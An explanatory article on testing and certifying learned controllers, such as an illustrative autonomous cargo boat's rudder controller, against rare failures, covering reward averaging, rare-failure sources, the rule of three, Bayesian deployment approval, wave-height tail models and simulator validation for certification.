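# Testing and certifying learned controllers against rare failures in extreme conditions

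## Learned controllers and the failures that ordinary tests miss

A controller is a program or device that keeps a machine doing what its operator wants, such as holding a ship on its heading or an aircraft level. Conventional controllers follow formulas written by an engineer. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training on recorded data or in a simulator. It is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numerical weights are adjusted during training. In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) describe this as a major shift for software testing, because the program's logic is learned rather than coded. This rules out one of the oldest ways of checking a program, which is to read it, because nobody can tell from a large network's weights what it will do in a storm.

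Learned controllers often do well in ordinary tests, but these tests are likely to miss rare failures, which are harmful outcomes with a very low probability. For example, a ship that capsizes once in many thousands of voyages will probably complete a hundred without capsizing.

### The closed loop

A 30-metre unmanned cargo boat with a learned rudder controller is running along an open coast with the waves behind it. The boat and all its figures are illustrative. Its sensors measure heading, position and roll (the sideways lean of the hull), and the controller uses these measurements to compute a rudder command. The steering gear, a hydraulic actuator, turns the rudder, which changes the boat's heading. The sensors measure the new heading and the cycle repeats. Controller and boat form a closed loop, in which each reacts to the other. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to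 Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback, calls the loop open when something breaks the cycle.

Feedback lets the boat hold its course even when nobody knows the exact load or current, because the controller corrects whatever error it measures. But according to FBSwiki, feedback can also cause instability and carry sensor noise into the machine's motion. Late corrections can make the boat unstable. If the rudder turns only after the boat has begun to swing back by itself, it pushes the boat further in the direction it is already moving, and the next correction has to be larger.

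Following seas, waves that travel in roughly the same direction as the boat, are hard for this loop to handle. A rudder steers by deflecting the water that flows past it. When a crest passes under the stern, the water there moves along with the boat, so the flow past the rudder weakens and the controller's commands lose much of their effect for some seconds. The boat may then swing side-on to the waves, which sailors call broaching, and the next crest can roll it over.

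The loop also makes a controller harder to test than a network that labels photographs, because a controller's actions, unlike the network's labels, affect the inputs that come next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a controller can be robust at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors compound over a long run.

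### Training and scoring by average reward

Reinforcement learning is a common training method. The program steers a simulated boat, and after each action a formula called the reward function returns a number, the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the program's weights to make actions that led to high total rewards more likely. Each simulated passage from start to finish is an episode, and the resulting rule that maps observations to actions is a policy.

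*2-Level Reinforcement Learning for Ships on Inland Waterways* (2023) describes a real rudder controller of this sort. Every five seconds, the network outputs a number between −1 and 1. The program multiplies it by 5° and adds the result to the current rudder angle, up to a limit of 20° on either side. The reward contains a term that shrinks exponentially with distance from the planned track, a term for course error, and a comfort term that subtracts the square of the rudder action to discourage needless steering. The reward does not account for roll, which is a reasonable omission on a river. For a boat in open water, the designer would presumably add a penalty for capsizing.

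Engineers then tend to judge the controller by the reward it was trained to increase. *Robust Path Following on Rivers Using Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) plots the reward for a tanker's rudder controller over 15 independent training runs of 3 million steps each, against a theoretical limit of 2,000. Its benchmark is a PID controller, the standard hand-designed kind, which computes a command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The PID controller's response tests began in a straight channel, with the vessel 14° off course and 50 metres off track. Tests like these are a good way to compare how well controllers steer in ordinary conditions. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, observe that evaluation generally still relies on expected return, the average total reward, under nominal test conditions.

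### What the average hides

Suppose the boat capsizes once in 100,000 episodes and the reward function subtracts 1,000 for a capsizing. The penalty then lowers the mean reward by 1,000 / 100,000 = 0.01, or five parts in a million on a scale that runs to 2,000. Scores also vary with the weather from one episode to the next. If their standard deviation is 50, the mean of 1,000 test episodes has a standard error of about 1.6, so a difference of 0.01 is too small to detect. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take 100 million episodes.

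A larger penalty looks like the obvious cure. At a million points per capsizing the true mean would fall by 10, which is easier to notice. But training can only use the episodes that actually occur, and 10,000 training episodes contain 0.1 capsizings on average. About nine sets of that size in ten contain none at all, and a penalty that never falls due has no effect on the weights, whatever its size. (Early in training a clumsy controller capsizes often and does learn from it. What remains afterwards is the capsizing that a competent controller meets once in 100,000 episodes.)

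Whether such a rate matters depends on how much the boats run. If an episode lasts an hour, one in 100,000 means one capsizing in about eleven years of continuous operation, which may sound tolerable for a single boat. A fleet of 100 running continuously would have one about every six weeks.

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between score and safety on CartPole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. Every step earns reward until the pole falls or the cart leaves the allowed area, so the reward covers the whole safety requirement. They chose six controllers with near-maximal average reward, built from decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests on the measurements and are easier to analyse than neural networks. They tried to prove that each controller stays safe for 200 steps, but no proof succeeded,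 and one got only as far as step 27. Ranking the controllers by score also gave a different order from ranking them by how far their proofs reached.

A missing proof is weaker evidence against a controller than an observed failure, because the method overestimates the states that the cart can reach and ran out of memory for some controllers. For two of the six, however, König and colleagues found episodes that broke the requirement. One of these two failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a random test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

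### Where rare failures come from

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, attributes most of the danger to unusual combinations of starting conditions, sensor noise and surroundings. Such combinations are one of four sources of failure, and a test that is good at exposing failures from one source can be useless for another.

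An extreme input, such as a single wave or gust larger than nearly all others, is the easiest cause of failure to picture. Perhaps no rudder angle would have saved the boat, or perhaps one would have and the controller chose badly because the measurements were far outside the range it was trained on.

Coincidences of ordinary inputs are harder to foresee. A boat may cope with a moderate wave lifting its stern, a gust from the side or a one-second compass dropout, but fail when all three happen together. If each is present one per cent of the time and they are independent, they coincide one time in a million. If the same storm causes all three, they may coincide as often as one time in 100, so assuming independence could underestimate the probability by a factor of 10,000. A Stanford AI Lab post mentions an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead.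 Its failures involved complex movements by the leading car that ordinary sampling would rarely have produced.

If the simulator is wrong, a failure that seems rare in simulation may not be rare at sea. For example, the simulated rudder might keep its full force while a crest passes under the stern, when a real rudder would lose some of it. Training then teaches the controller to rely on force that the real rudder doesn't have, and further simulated episodes reinforce the mistake.

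A degraded sensor or actuator changes the control loop even when the sea conditions stay the same. For example, the compass may drift by a few degrees, or a worn pump may turn the rudder at half speed. GS and colleagues test for such faults by adding noise to the measurements the controller receives and to the commands it sends. They vary both noise levels over a grid and count the failures at each point to map where the controller is still acceptable. An episode counts as a failure if the controller breaks a safety limit or does not complete its task. Without the second condition, a controller that ended every episode immediately would have no recorded failures. The map covers only the disturbances that the testers add, so it does not cover faults that differ greatly from noise, such as a rudder jammed hard over.

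### Rare conditions and unfamiliar ones

Three questions about a condition are separate: how rare it is, whether the machine may work in it, and whether training included it. The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which the machine may work. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a safety code for autonomous vessels in May 2026, with effect from 1 July, according to IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)*. Under the code, published in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), designers should document the conditions in which each autonomous function operates safely, including geographical boundaries, maximum wind speed and wave heights, as well as reasonably foreseeable malfunctions. The function should be able to detect whether it is still inside these limits.

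Suppose the cargo boat's operating domain is coastal water with winds up to 20 metres per second and waves up to 4 metres. The nominal distribution specifies how often each condition should occur in real operation. For example, waves might be half a metre high on most days and close to 4 metres for a few hours a year. Those few hours are rare but lie within the nominal distribution. A tester can simulate them as often as the budget allows, then weight the results by how often such conditions should occur.

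Engineers cannot make this correction for conditions outside the nominal distribution. If the distribution describes only boats with properly stowed cargo, any failure probability computed from it leaves out boats whose cargo has shifted, even if the calculation is exact. DNV states that its own statistical guarantees hold only if the nominal distribution is appropriate and the simulator or test rig reflects the real system well enough.

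Conditions can be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the controller's training, without being severe or rare. If the training simulator produced only long ocean swell, a short, steep 1.5-metre chop over a sandbank is out-of-distribution, even though it is well within the boat's operating domain and may occur every week.

### Safety margin

Passing a test does not show how close the controller came to failing. The safety margin is how much conditions, delays or model errors can worsen before the machine fails, and two controllers with the same average score can have very different margins. For a simplified steering loop, the margin can be calculated exactly.

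Let the controller turn the boat back towards its course at a rate of *k* times the measured heading error. Waves disturb the heading at random with strength *q*, and the compass adds random noise of strength *r*. With no delay in the loop, the mean squared heading error settles at

*q* / (2*k*) + *k r* / 2.

A larger *k* suppresses the waves better, which shrinks the first term, but it also passes more compass noise to the rudder, which enlarges the second. With *q* = 0.16 and *r* = 1 in suitable units, a gentle controller with *k* = 0.2 per second has an error of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A brisk one with *k* = 0.8 per second has an error of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so the two tie if they are scored by mean squared error.

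A delay between measurement and correction makes a loop of this form unstable once *k* times the delay exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. The gentle controller tolerates delays of up to 7.9 seconds and the brisk one only 2.0. If worn steering gear and a slow sensor filter together add three seconds of delay, the boat with the gentle controller holds its course, while the other swings in ever wider arcs. A related problem affected an X-15 rocket plane in 1967, whose controller adjusted its own gain, the counterpart of *k*. A neural network has no single *k* to put into the formula, so the delay it can tolerate is harder to determine.

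### Three searches and a proof

Engineers often have to treat a learned controller as a black box, a system they can run but whose inner workings are hidden or too complex to reason about. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines three tasks for this situation. Here, **x** is the whole sequence of disturbances in one run (waves, gusts, sensor errors), *f*(**x**) is the resulting motion, and ψ is the safety requirement, for instance that roll never exceeds 50°. The nominal distribution gives each sequence a probability density *p*(**x**).

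- Falsification: find any **x** for which *f*(**x**) violates ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all such **x**, find the one with the largest *p*(**x**).
- Failure probability estimation: compute *P*<sub>fail</sub>, the probability that *f*(**x**) violates ψ when **x** follows *p*.

Falsification needs no probabilities and gives the designer something concrete to repair, but finding a hundred capsizings this way does not show how often the boat will capsize. The search might return a 4-metre wave that arrives just as the compass fails. The most likely failure might instead be three 2.5-metre waves in a row with a full load, which should worry the owner far more. Thousands of sequences that are each less likely than this one may still account for most of the total risk, and only the estimate of *P*<sub>fail</sub> adds them up. Corso and colleagues single out that estimate as important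 for acceptance and certification.

All three tasks are hard because there are so many possible sequences of disturbances to search. A ten-minute run with a new disturbance every five seconds has 120 steps, and with ten possible disturbances at each step there are 10<sup>120</sup> sequences. Sampling cannot cover them all, so a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

Formal verification, which aims to prove that a controller has no failures, is a separate task from searching for them. It works from a mathematical model of the controller and the machine and covers every case the model allows. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also separates the two, covering sampling-based failure analysis before formal methods. König and colleagues acknowledge that their proof holds only for a known model of the dynamics and a bounded number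 of steps, and that the effort grows with the size of the controller and the number of quantities that describe the machine's state. CartPole has only four such quantities, but most of their verification runs on it ran out of memory before step 200.

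## What a run of tests without failure proves

The simplest evidence about a learned controller is a count of test runs and failures. If the cargo boat completes 3,000 simulated passages without capsizing, its failure probability is probably small, but not necessarily zero. Elementary statistics gives an upper bound on that probability from the count. The calculation doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it applies equally to a neural network and a hand-designed PID controller.

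### The rule of three

Let *p* be the unknown probability that a run ends in failure. Suppose that *p* is the same for every run and that the runs are independent. One run ends safely with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* runs all end safely with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

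For small *p* this is very close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 2.996/*n*. Statisticians round it to 3/*n* and call it the rule of three. The 3,000 clean passages therefore support a claim of at most about 1 capsizing in 1,000 passages. A boat that capsized that often would average three capsizings in 3,000 passages.

The 95% means that if testers apply the method to many controllers, the true failure probability will exceed the bound in at most 5% of cases. To say that this particular boat has a 95% chance of being safe enough, testers must also assume how likely that was before the test.

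The test can also fail controllers that meet the requirement. An owner who will accept one capsizing in 100,000 passages needs to see 300,000 passages without one. A boat that just meets the requirement has a 5% chance of completing them all. A boat ten times safer has a 74% chance, and a boat needs to be nearly 60 times safer to have a 95% chance.

If some runs fail, the bound comes from the probability of seeing at most *k* failures in *n* runs, which is the sum of

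C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>

over *i* from 0 to *k*. Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* runs fail. Setting the sum to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the bound, a step that statisticians call inverting the binomial tail.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on *p* | Runs needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
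| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 17,000 |

A single failure increases the number of runs needed to support the same claim by more than half. Testers should fix the number of runs in advance, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad controller extra chances to pass.

### Targets out of reach of testing

For catastrophic failures of airliner systems, the usual target is a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine. Testing ten thousand machines day and night would still take 34 years.

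Butler and Finelli made this case for ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target is ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> per ten-hour mission, and their test runs until failures appear. With one unit on test, a system that just meets the target would take 1.14 million years on average to fail. To distinguish that system from one ten times worse, they would wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 units.

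Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first, reliability growth modeling, extrapolates from the record of bugs found and fixed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the level needed for a flight control system handling ten inputs a second. They estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

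The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, and each fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 10<sup>12</sup> executions. At one execution per second, the system's failure probability is about 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour. Without independence, according to Butler and Finelli, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10<sup>−2</sup>, and showing where it lies takes as much testing as before. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

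Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), explain why programs written by separate teams fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to be a hard one, and another program is more likely to fail on it too. Three networks trained in one simulator would presumably also fail together, because all three would be trained on the same simulator errors.

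According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an observer starts with no particular belief about a system and watches it run for *t* hours without failure, the chance that it will run another *t* hours without failure is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of getting through the next thousand, but little evidence about the next billion. One solution is to design the surrounding system so that it relies less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidance of the time did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability better than 10<sup>−4</sup> per demand for safety-critical software. Supporting a claim of 10<sup>−4</sup> takes about 30,000 demands without failure, which is feasible to test.

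These infeasibility results depend on how fast tests run. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month could reach their target in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second, but they thought such cases irrelevant to real-time control. Fast simulators have weakened that objection. If a simple boat simulator runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 processors, 3 billion simulated hours take 125 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but say the main doubt then becomes whether testers can trust the test equipment and the program that decides what counts as a failure. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that others read into their earlier paper, because the feasible amount of testing depends on the system and the budget.

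### How far a car must drive

Cars have a less demanding benchmark, because human drivers fail more often than airliner systems. In the United States in 2013, road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the policy research institute RAND, calculates that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

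Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate is 20% lower than the human one, the fleet must drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence. That would take some 500 years, and about 99 people would die during the driving. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one are enough to show, at the same confidence, that the cars' injury rate is no higher.

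Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record rules out only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, which is about 210 times the rate for human drivers.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, accepts RAND's arithmetic but asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, the distance Kalra and Paddock give for measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads would no longer be a test before release, and other road users would bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

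### Approval from a prior and a posterior

Engineers usually know something about a controller before the test. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. Multiplying the prior at each failure rate by the probability of the observed results at that rate, then rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution that a consistent observer should hold after the test.

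The beta distribution is a convenient prior for pass-or-fail trials. It gives the probability of success, *s*, a density proportional to *s*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *s*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>. After *S* successes and *F* failures, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* + *S* and *b* + *F*. With *a* = *b* = 1, the prior is flat, so every success rate is equally likely at the start. After *n* clean runs, the probability that the failure rate is below a limit *p*<sub>0</sub> is 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*n*+1</sup>. For 3,000 runs and a limit of 1 in 1,000, this is 95%, which agrees with the rule of three.

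In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) based an approval rule on this posterior. They tested 12 controllers in a simplified two-dimensional landing simulator with random starting conditions, sensor noise and other disturbances. Ten were snapshots saved after every million steps of training with one method, PPO, and two came from another, SAC. A landing counted as safe only if the position, vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch at touchdown were all within limits and both landing legs made contact.

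Jiang and Yang required each controller to have at least a 95% chance of landing safely. They started with a flat prior and updated it after each simulated landing, or rollout. They approved a controller once the posterior probability that it met the requirement reached 95%, and rejected it if that probability fell to 5%. They made no decision before 30 rollouts and stopped at 100. Nine controllers were rejected within 32 rollouts, and one SAC controller was approved. Two PPO controllers had been neither approved nor rejected after 100. One of these had landed safely 95.7% of the time, so a tester who only compared the success rate with 95% would have approved it, but the posterior probability that it met the requirement was only 57%.

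Two of the published figures do not fit the rule. Jiang and Yang report approval at rollout 74, but with a flat prior a controller passes after 58 landings with no failures or 92 with one. The 95.7% cannot be a share of 100 landings, which would be a whole percentage, and the 57% corresponds to 96 successes. The errors do not affect the logic of the method, but they make the individual results less reliable.

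The requirement itself is a bigger limitation, because the 95% that Jiang and Yang describe as a representative high-reliability requirement allows one bad landing in 20. Raising it to 99.9% would increase the minimum from 58 clean landings to 2,994. Checking after every landing also gives a controller more than one chance to pass. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 5% has a 5.1% chance of passing at landing 58, and a further chance at landing 92 raises the total to 7.8%. If a team tests 12 such controllers independently, the probability that at least one passes is about 62%. A Bayesian can reply that early stopping does not distort the posterior, but that reply depends on having a sound prior. Jiang and Yang leave it to future work to measure how often their rule approves inadequate controllers.

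### How much the prior decides

In the beta prior, *a* works like a number of successes from before the test. With *b* = 1, an assessor who raises *a* from 1 to 40 needs 19 clean landings instead of 58, because the assessor's opinion replaces the other 39.

Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example. Suppose a system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and has so far run for 1,000 hours without one. Under one prior that makes this evidence sufficient, the observer must have put the chance of surviving a million hours at 46% before the test began. The test raises that chance by four percentage points, and by even less under the other priors they considered.

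Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by asking the assessor for less. Instead of a whole distribution, the assessor states a single belief that evidence can support: for example, a probability *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal *ε*. Many priors are consistent with that belief. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the required limit *p*<sub>0</sub>, which is looser than *ε*. This worst prior places the probability *θ* exactly at *ε*, so that good controllers are only just good. It places the rest just above *p*<sub>0</sub>, where bad controllers are hardest to expose. After *n* clean runs, the confidence that the failure rate is within *p*<sub>0</sub> is at least

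*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>].

With a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000, an assessor who starts with *θ* = 0.9 reaches 95% confidence after about 830 clean runs. With *θ* = 0.5 it takes 3,270, slightly more than the rule of three requires, and with *θ* = 0.1 it takes 5,710. The number of runs still depends on the prior, but only through *θ*, which other people can challenge.

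A high *θ* is difficult to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. If nothing was known about the method beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To justify *θ* = 0.9 this way, a boat builder would need eight earlier controllers from the same training process, all known to meet the goal of 1 in 10,000. Showing that each one meets it takes about 30,000 runs without failure. Still, it is reasonable to give some credit for earlier work. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes reworking the RAND problem by asking how much driving adds to the confidence developers already had, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first.

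### When the trials do not count in full

All these calculations assume what the same contributor calls "invariance of everything". The contributor defends the assumption as a check on exaggerated claims, because evidence that is insufficient under ideal conditions is also insufficient in practice. Evidence that meets the bound may still be insufficient, because real test programmes depart from the ideal in at least three ways.

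Trials may not be independent. Suppose the 3,000 passages consist of 30 simulated storms with 100 passages in each. If the storm alone determines whether the boat capsizes, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to almost 1 in 10. In practice the storm will determine only part of the outcome, so the true bound lies between the two. Jiang and Yang assume that testers draw the starting conditions, disturbances and random seeds afresh for every landing. That assumption fails for a fleet at sea, because boats on the same coast meet the same weather.

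The controller may also change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a software fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it might be. They see no way to gain confidence in the fix except another long period without failure. Retraining a neural network changes more than most fixes do, since it can alter every weight at once. Among Jiang and Yang's PPO controllers, the success rate fell from 94% after 7 million training steps to 87% after 8 million, then recovered to 96% after 10 million. Each figure comes from only about 100 landings, so chance may explain part of the drop, but testers cannot assume that more training makes a controller safer. They can cheaply repeat 3,000 simulated passages after each update, but sea trials are expensive to repeat, and a controller that keeps learning in service never stays the same long enough to complete them.

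Finally, the trials may not match real operation. Suppose the cargo boat meets steep following seas on one passage in 1,000 and capsizes in half of them, a failure rate of 1 in 2,000. It has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 passages without capsizing, and if it does, the resulting bound of 1 in 1,000 is correct. If the owner then moves the boat to a route where one passage in 20 has such seas, the failure rate rises to 1 in 40. That is 25 times the bound, even though the controller is the same and the original calculation was correct.

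An inaccurate simulator has a similar effect, and running it for longer does not help. If an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulator misses a way the boat could capsize, no number of simulated passages without failure can raise confidence in the real boat above 99%. Only comparing the simulator with measurements from real waves and hulls can reduce that 1%.

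## Modelling extreme conditions and checking the simulator against physical trials

Every simulated test needs a bounded operating domain, a probability model of the conditions inside it, and a model of the boat itself.

### A joint model of the conditions

The limits of the cargo boat's operating domain leave open how often each condition occurs and which conditions occur together. The nominal distribution has to supply both. Testers can build it as a joint probability model, a chain in which each factor depends on the ones before it:

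*p*(height) × *p*(period | height) × *p*(gust | height, period) × *p*(sensor fault | height, period, gust).

For a given height, a wave's period (the time between crests) determines how steep it is. In deep water, a wave with a period of *T* seconds is about 1.56 *T*<sup>2</sup> metres long. A 4-metre wave with a period of 12 seconds is 225 metres long and lifts the boat gently, but with a period of 6 seconds it is 56 metres long and four times as steep. If testers draw height and period independently, some of their 4-metre waves will have a period of 3 seconds and a length of 14 metres. Real waves break once their height reaches about a seventh of their length, so a simulated capsize in such a wave is an artefact of the model.

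The simulator also needs to model how long sensor faults last. A compass that is unavailable 1% of the time might drop out for one second in every 100, or for ten minutes about every 17 hours. The boat will probably survive the one-second gaps, but a ten-minute gap in following seas could be fatal.

Simulators built for training often simplify the weather. *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) models currents, wind and waves as Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes, random disturbances that continually drift back towards zero. It caps the force from wind and waves at a fraction of what the vessel's actuators can produce. This is sensible for teaching a controller to follow a track, but the simulator never produces a gust strong enough to overpower the vessel, so it can't test how the controller copes with one.

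### How the assumed tail changes the answer

The rarest conditions are the ones for which there is least data, so testers usually fit a formula to the common conditions and extend it. The Weibull distribution is a frequent choice for wave heights. With scale *a* and shape *k*, the probability that a wave height exceeds *h* is

exp[−(*h*/*a*)<sup>*k*</sup>].

Suppose an ocean-going vessel's controller fails in every run where the wave height exceeds 9 metres and in no others. Two analysts fit the same wave records with a scale parameter of 2.5 metres, but one chooses a shape parameter of 1.3 and the other 1.5.

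| Wave height exceeded | Shape 1.3 | Shape 1.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 15.8% | 13.2% | 1.2 |
| 6 m | 4.4% | 2.4% | 1.8 |
| 9 m | 0.51% | 0.11% | 4.7 |
| 12 m | 0.046% | 0.0027% | 17 |

The second fit makes the same vessel and controller look almost five times safer. More simulations would make each analyst's estimate more precise, but would not remove the difference between them.

The records may not show which fit is right either. In 200 independent observations, the chance of seeing no wave above 9 metres is 36% if the first fit is right and 81% if the second is. Extreme value theory is a better-founded way to extend the tail, but it still needs data. Sometimes physics helps more. For example, waves in water 10 metres deep break at roughly 8 metres, so both fits would overestimate the chance of a 9-metre wave there. If the choice is still unclear, testers can at least report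 the failure probability under every fit consistent with the records.

### Checking the simulator's code and its predictions

Aviation engineers have worked out in some detail how to check a simulator, because many failures are too dangerous to try in flight. In *Preliminary Guidelines for a Requirements-Based Approach to Certification by Simulation for Rotorcraft*, van 't Hoff, Lu and colleagues (2022) separate verification from validation. Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. Engineers first check the code, then estimate the numerical error in a particular solution, for example by halving the time step and seeing how much the predicted roll changes. Validation means comparing the predictions with measurements from the real machine.

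A difference between prediction and measurement has several possible causes. van 't Hoff and colleagues write it as

*δ*<sub>c</sub> = *δ*<sub>model</sub> + (*δ*<sub>num</sub> + *δ*<sub>inp</sub> − *δ*<sub>r</sub>),

where *δ*<sub>model</sub> is the error from the modelling assumptions, *δ*<sub>num</sub> the numerical error, *δ*<sub>inp</sub> the error from wrong inputs such as the boat's weight, and *δ*<sub>r</sub> the measurement error. Nobody knows the three terms in brackets exactly, but engineers can estimate a standard uncertainty for each. If the errors are independent, the uncertainties combine to

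*u*<sub>val</sub> = √(*u*<sub>num</sub><sup>2</sup> + *u*<sub>inp</sub><sup>2</sup> + *u*<sub>r</sub><sup>2</sup>).

Suppose the simulator predicts a maximum roll of 12° in a sharp turn and the real boat rolls 15°. With uncertainties of 0.5° for the numerics, 1° for the inputs and 0.5° for the measurement, *u*<sub>val</sub> is 1.2°. The 3° difference is much larger than this, so it probably comes from the modelling assumptions, and the engineers should revise them.

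Now suppose nobody has weighed the cargo properly, and the input uncertainty is 4°. Then *u*<sub>val</sub> is 4.1°, and the same 3° difference falls within it. By the rule of van 't Hoff and colleagues, the model is now as precise as the available data and software allow. This conclusion is correct but weak, since the simulator passed only because the testers knew less about the boat. An acceptance limit on the error, agreed before the comparison, prevents this. Van 't Hoff and colleagues recommend that the applicant settle such limits with the authority at the start, based on how much the certification will rely on the simulation.

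They also advise engineers to validate components first and the whole machine last. In a whole-boat trial, a rudder model that is too strong can cancel out a hull model that resists turning too much, so the simulated track matches the real one even though both models are wrong. If engineers tune the parameters to fit a trial, they should keep each one physically plausible and check that the components still match their own test data.

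### Agreement in mild conditions

A simulator can match every measurement in calm weather and still be badly wrong in a storm, because effects that are too small to notice in one may dominate in the other. Take an illustrative hull whose righting moment, the tendency to roll back upright, is proportional to

*φ* [1 − (*φ*/60°)<sup>2</sup>]

at a roll angle *φ*. A simplified simulator leaves out the part in square brackets. At a roll of 5° its error is 0.7%, which ordinary trials would hardly detect. At 45° it makes the righting moment 2.3 times too strong. At 60° the real hull has no righting moment left and capsizes, but the simulated one still swings back.

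For this reason, van 't Hoff and colleagues distinguish the domain of validation, where test data exist, from the domain of extrapolation, where they don't. They call for close scrutiny wherever the physics changes sharply between the two. They also allow models fitted to whole-aircraft data, with no physics built in, to be used only for conditions between the measured points. The same restriction would presumably apply to a neural-network simulator trained on recorded voyages, however well it reproduces them.

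One way to judge a prediction is to divide the margin *M* between the predicted value and the required limit by the prediction's uncertainty *U*. The result is called the confidence ratio. Suppose a boat must not roll beyond 50°. In 3-metre waves, the simulator predicts 38° with an uncertainty of 4°, which gives a ratio of 12/4 = 3. In 4-metre waves, for which there are no measurements, it predicts 44° with an uncertainty of 8°, which gives a ratio of 6/8 = 0.75. The boat passes in both simulations, but in the second the uncertainty is larger than the margin. The ratio's main weakness is that *U* depends partly on the analyst's judgement outside the measured conditions.

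Calling a simulator "validated" can also hide differences in how reliable it is for each of a machine's responses. *Building Credible VTOL Flight Models for Handling Quality Certification by Simulation* examines a model of a vertical take-off aircraft as it slows to a hover. It compares the effect of the model's uncertainty with the largest change in the aircraft's response that a pilot would not notice. The fore-and-aft response mostly stayed within that limit, but the vertical response to fore-and-aft commands exceeded it for some of the uncertain configurations, which matched variability seen in flight tests.

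### Simulation as certification evidence

European helicopter rules already accept calculations in place of tests if they are based on test results and equally accurate. Padfield, van 't Hoff and colleagues, in *Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation and Analysis*, set out four degrees of reliance on a simulation:

- De-risking: the simulation only helps to prepare the flight tests.
- Critical-point analysis: it identifies which conditions to fly.
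- Partial credit: it replaces some of the flight tests for a requirement.
- Full credit: it replaces all of them.

They acknowledge that much work remains before simulation alone can earn full credit.

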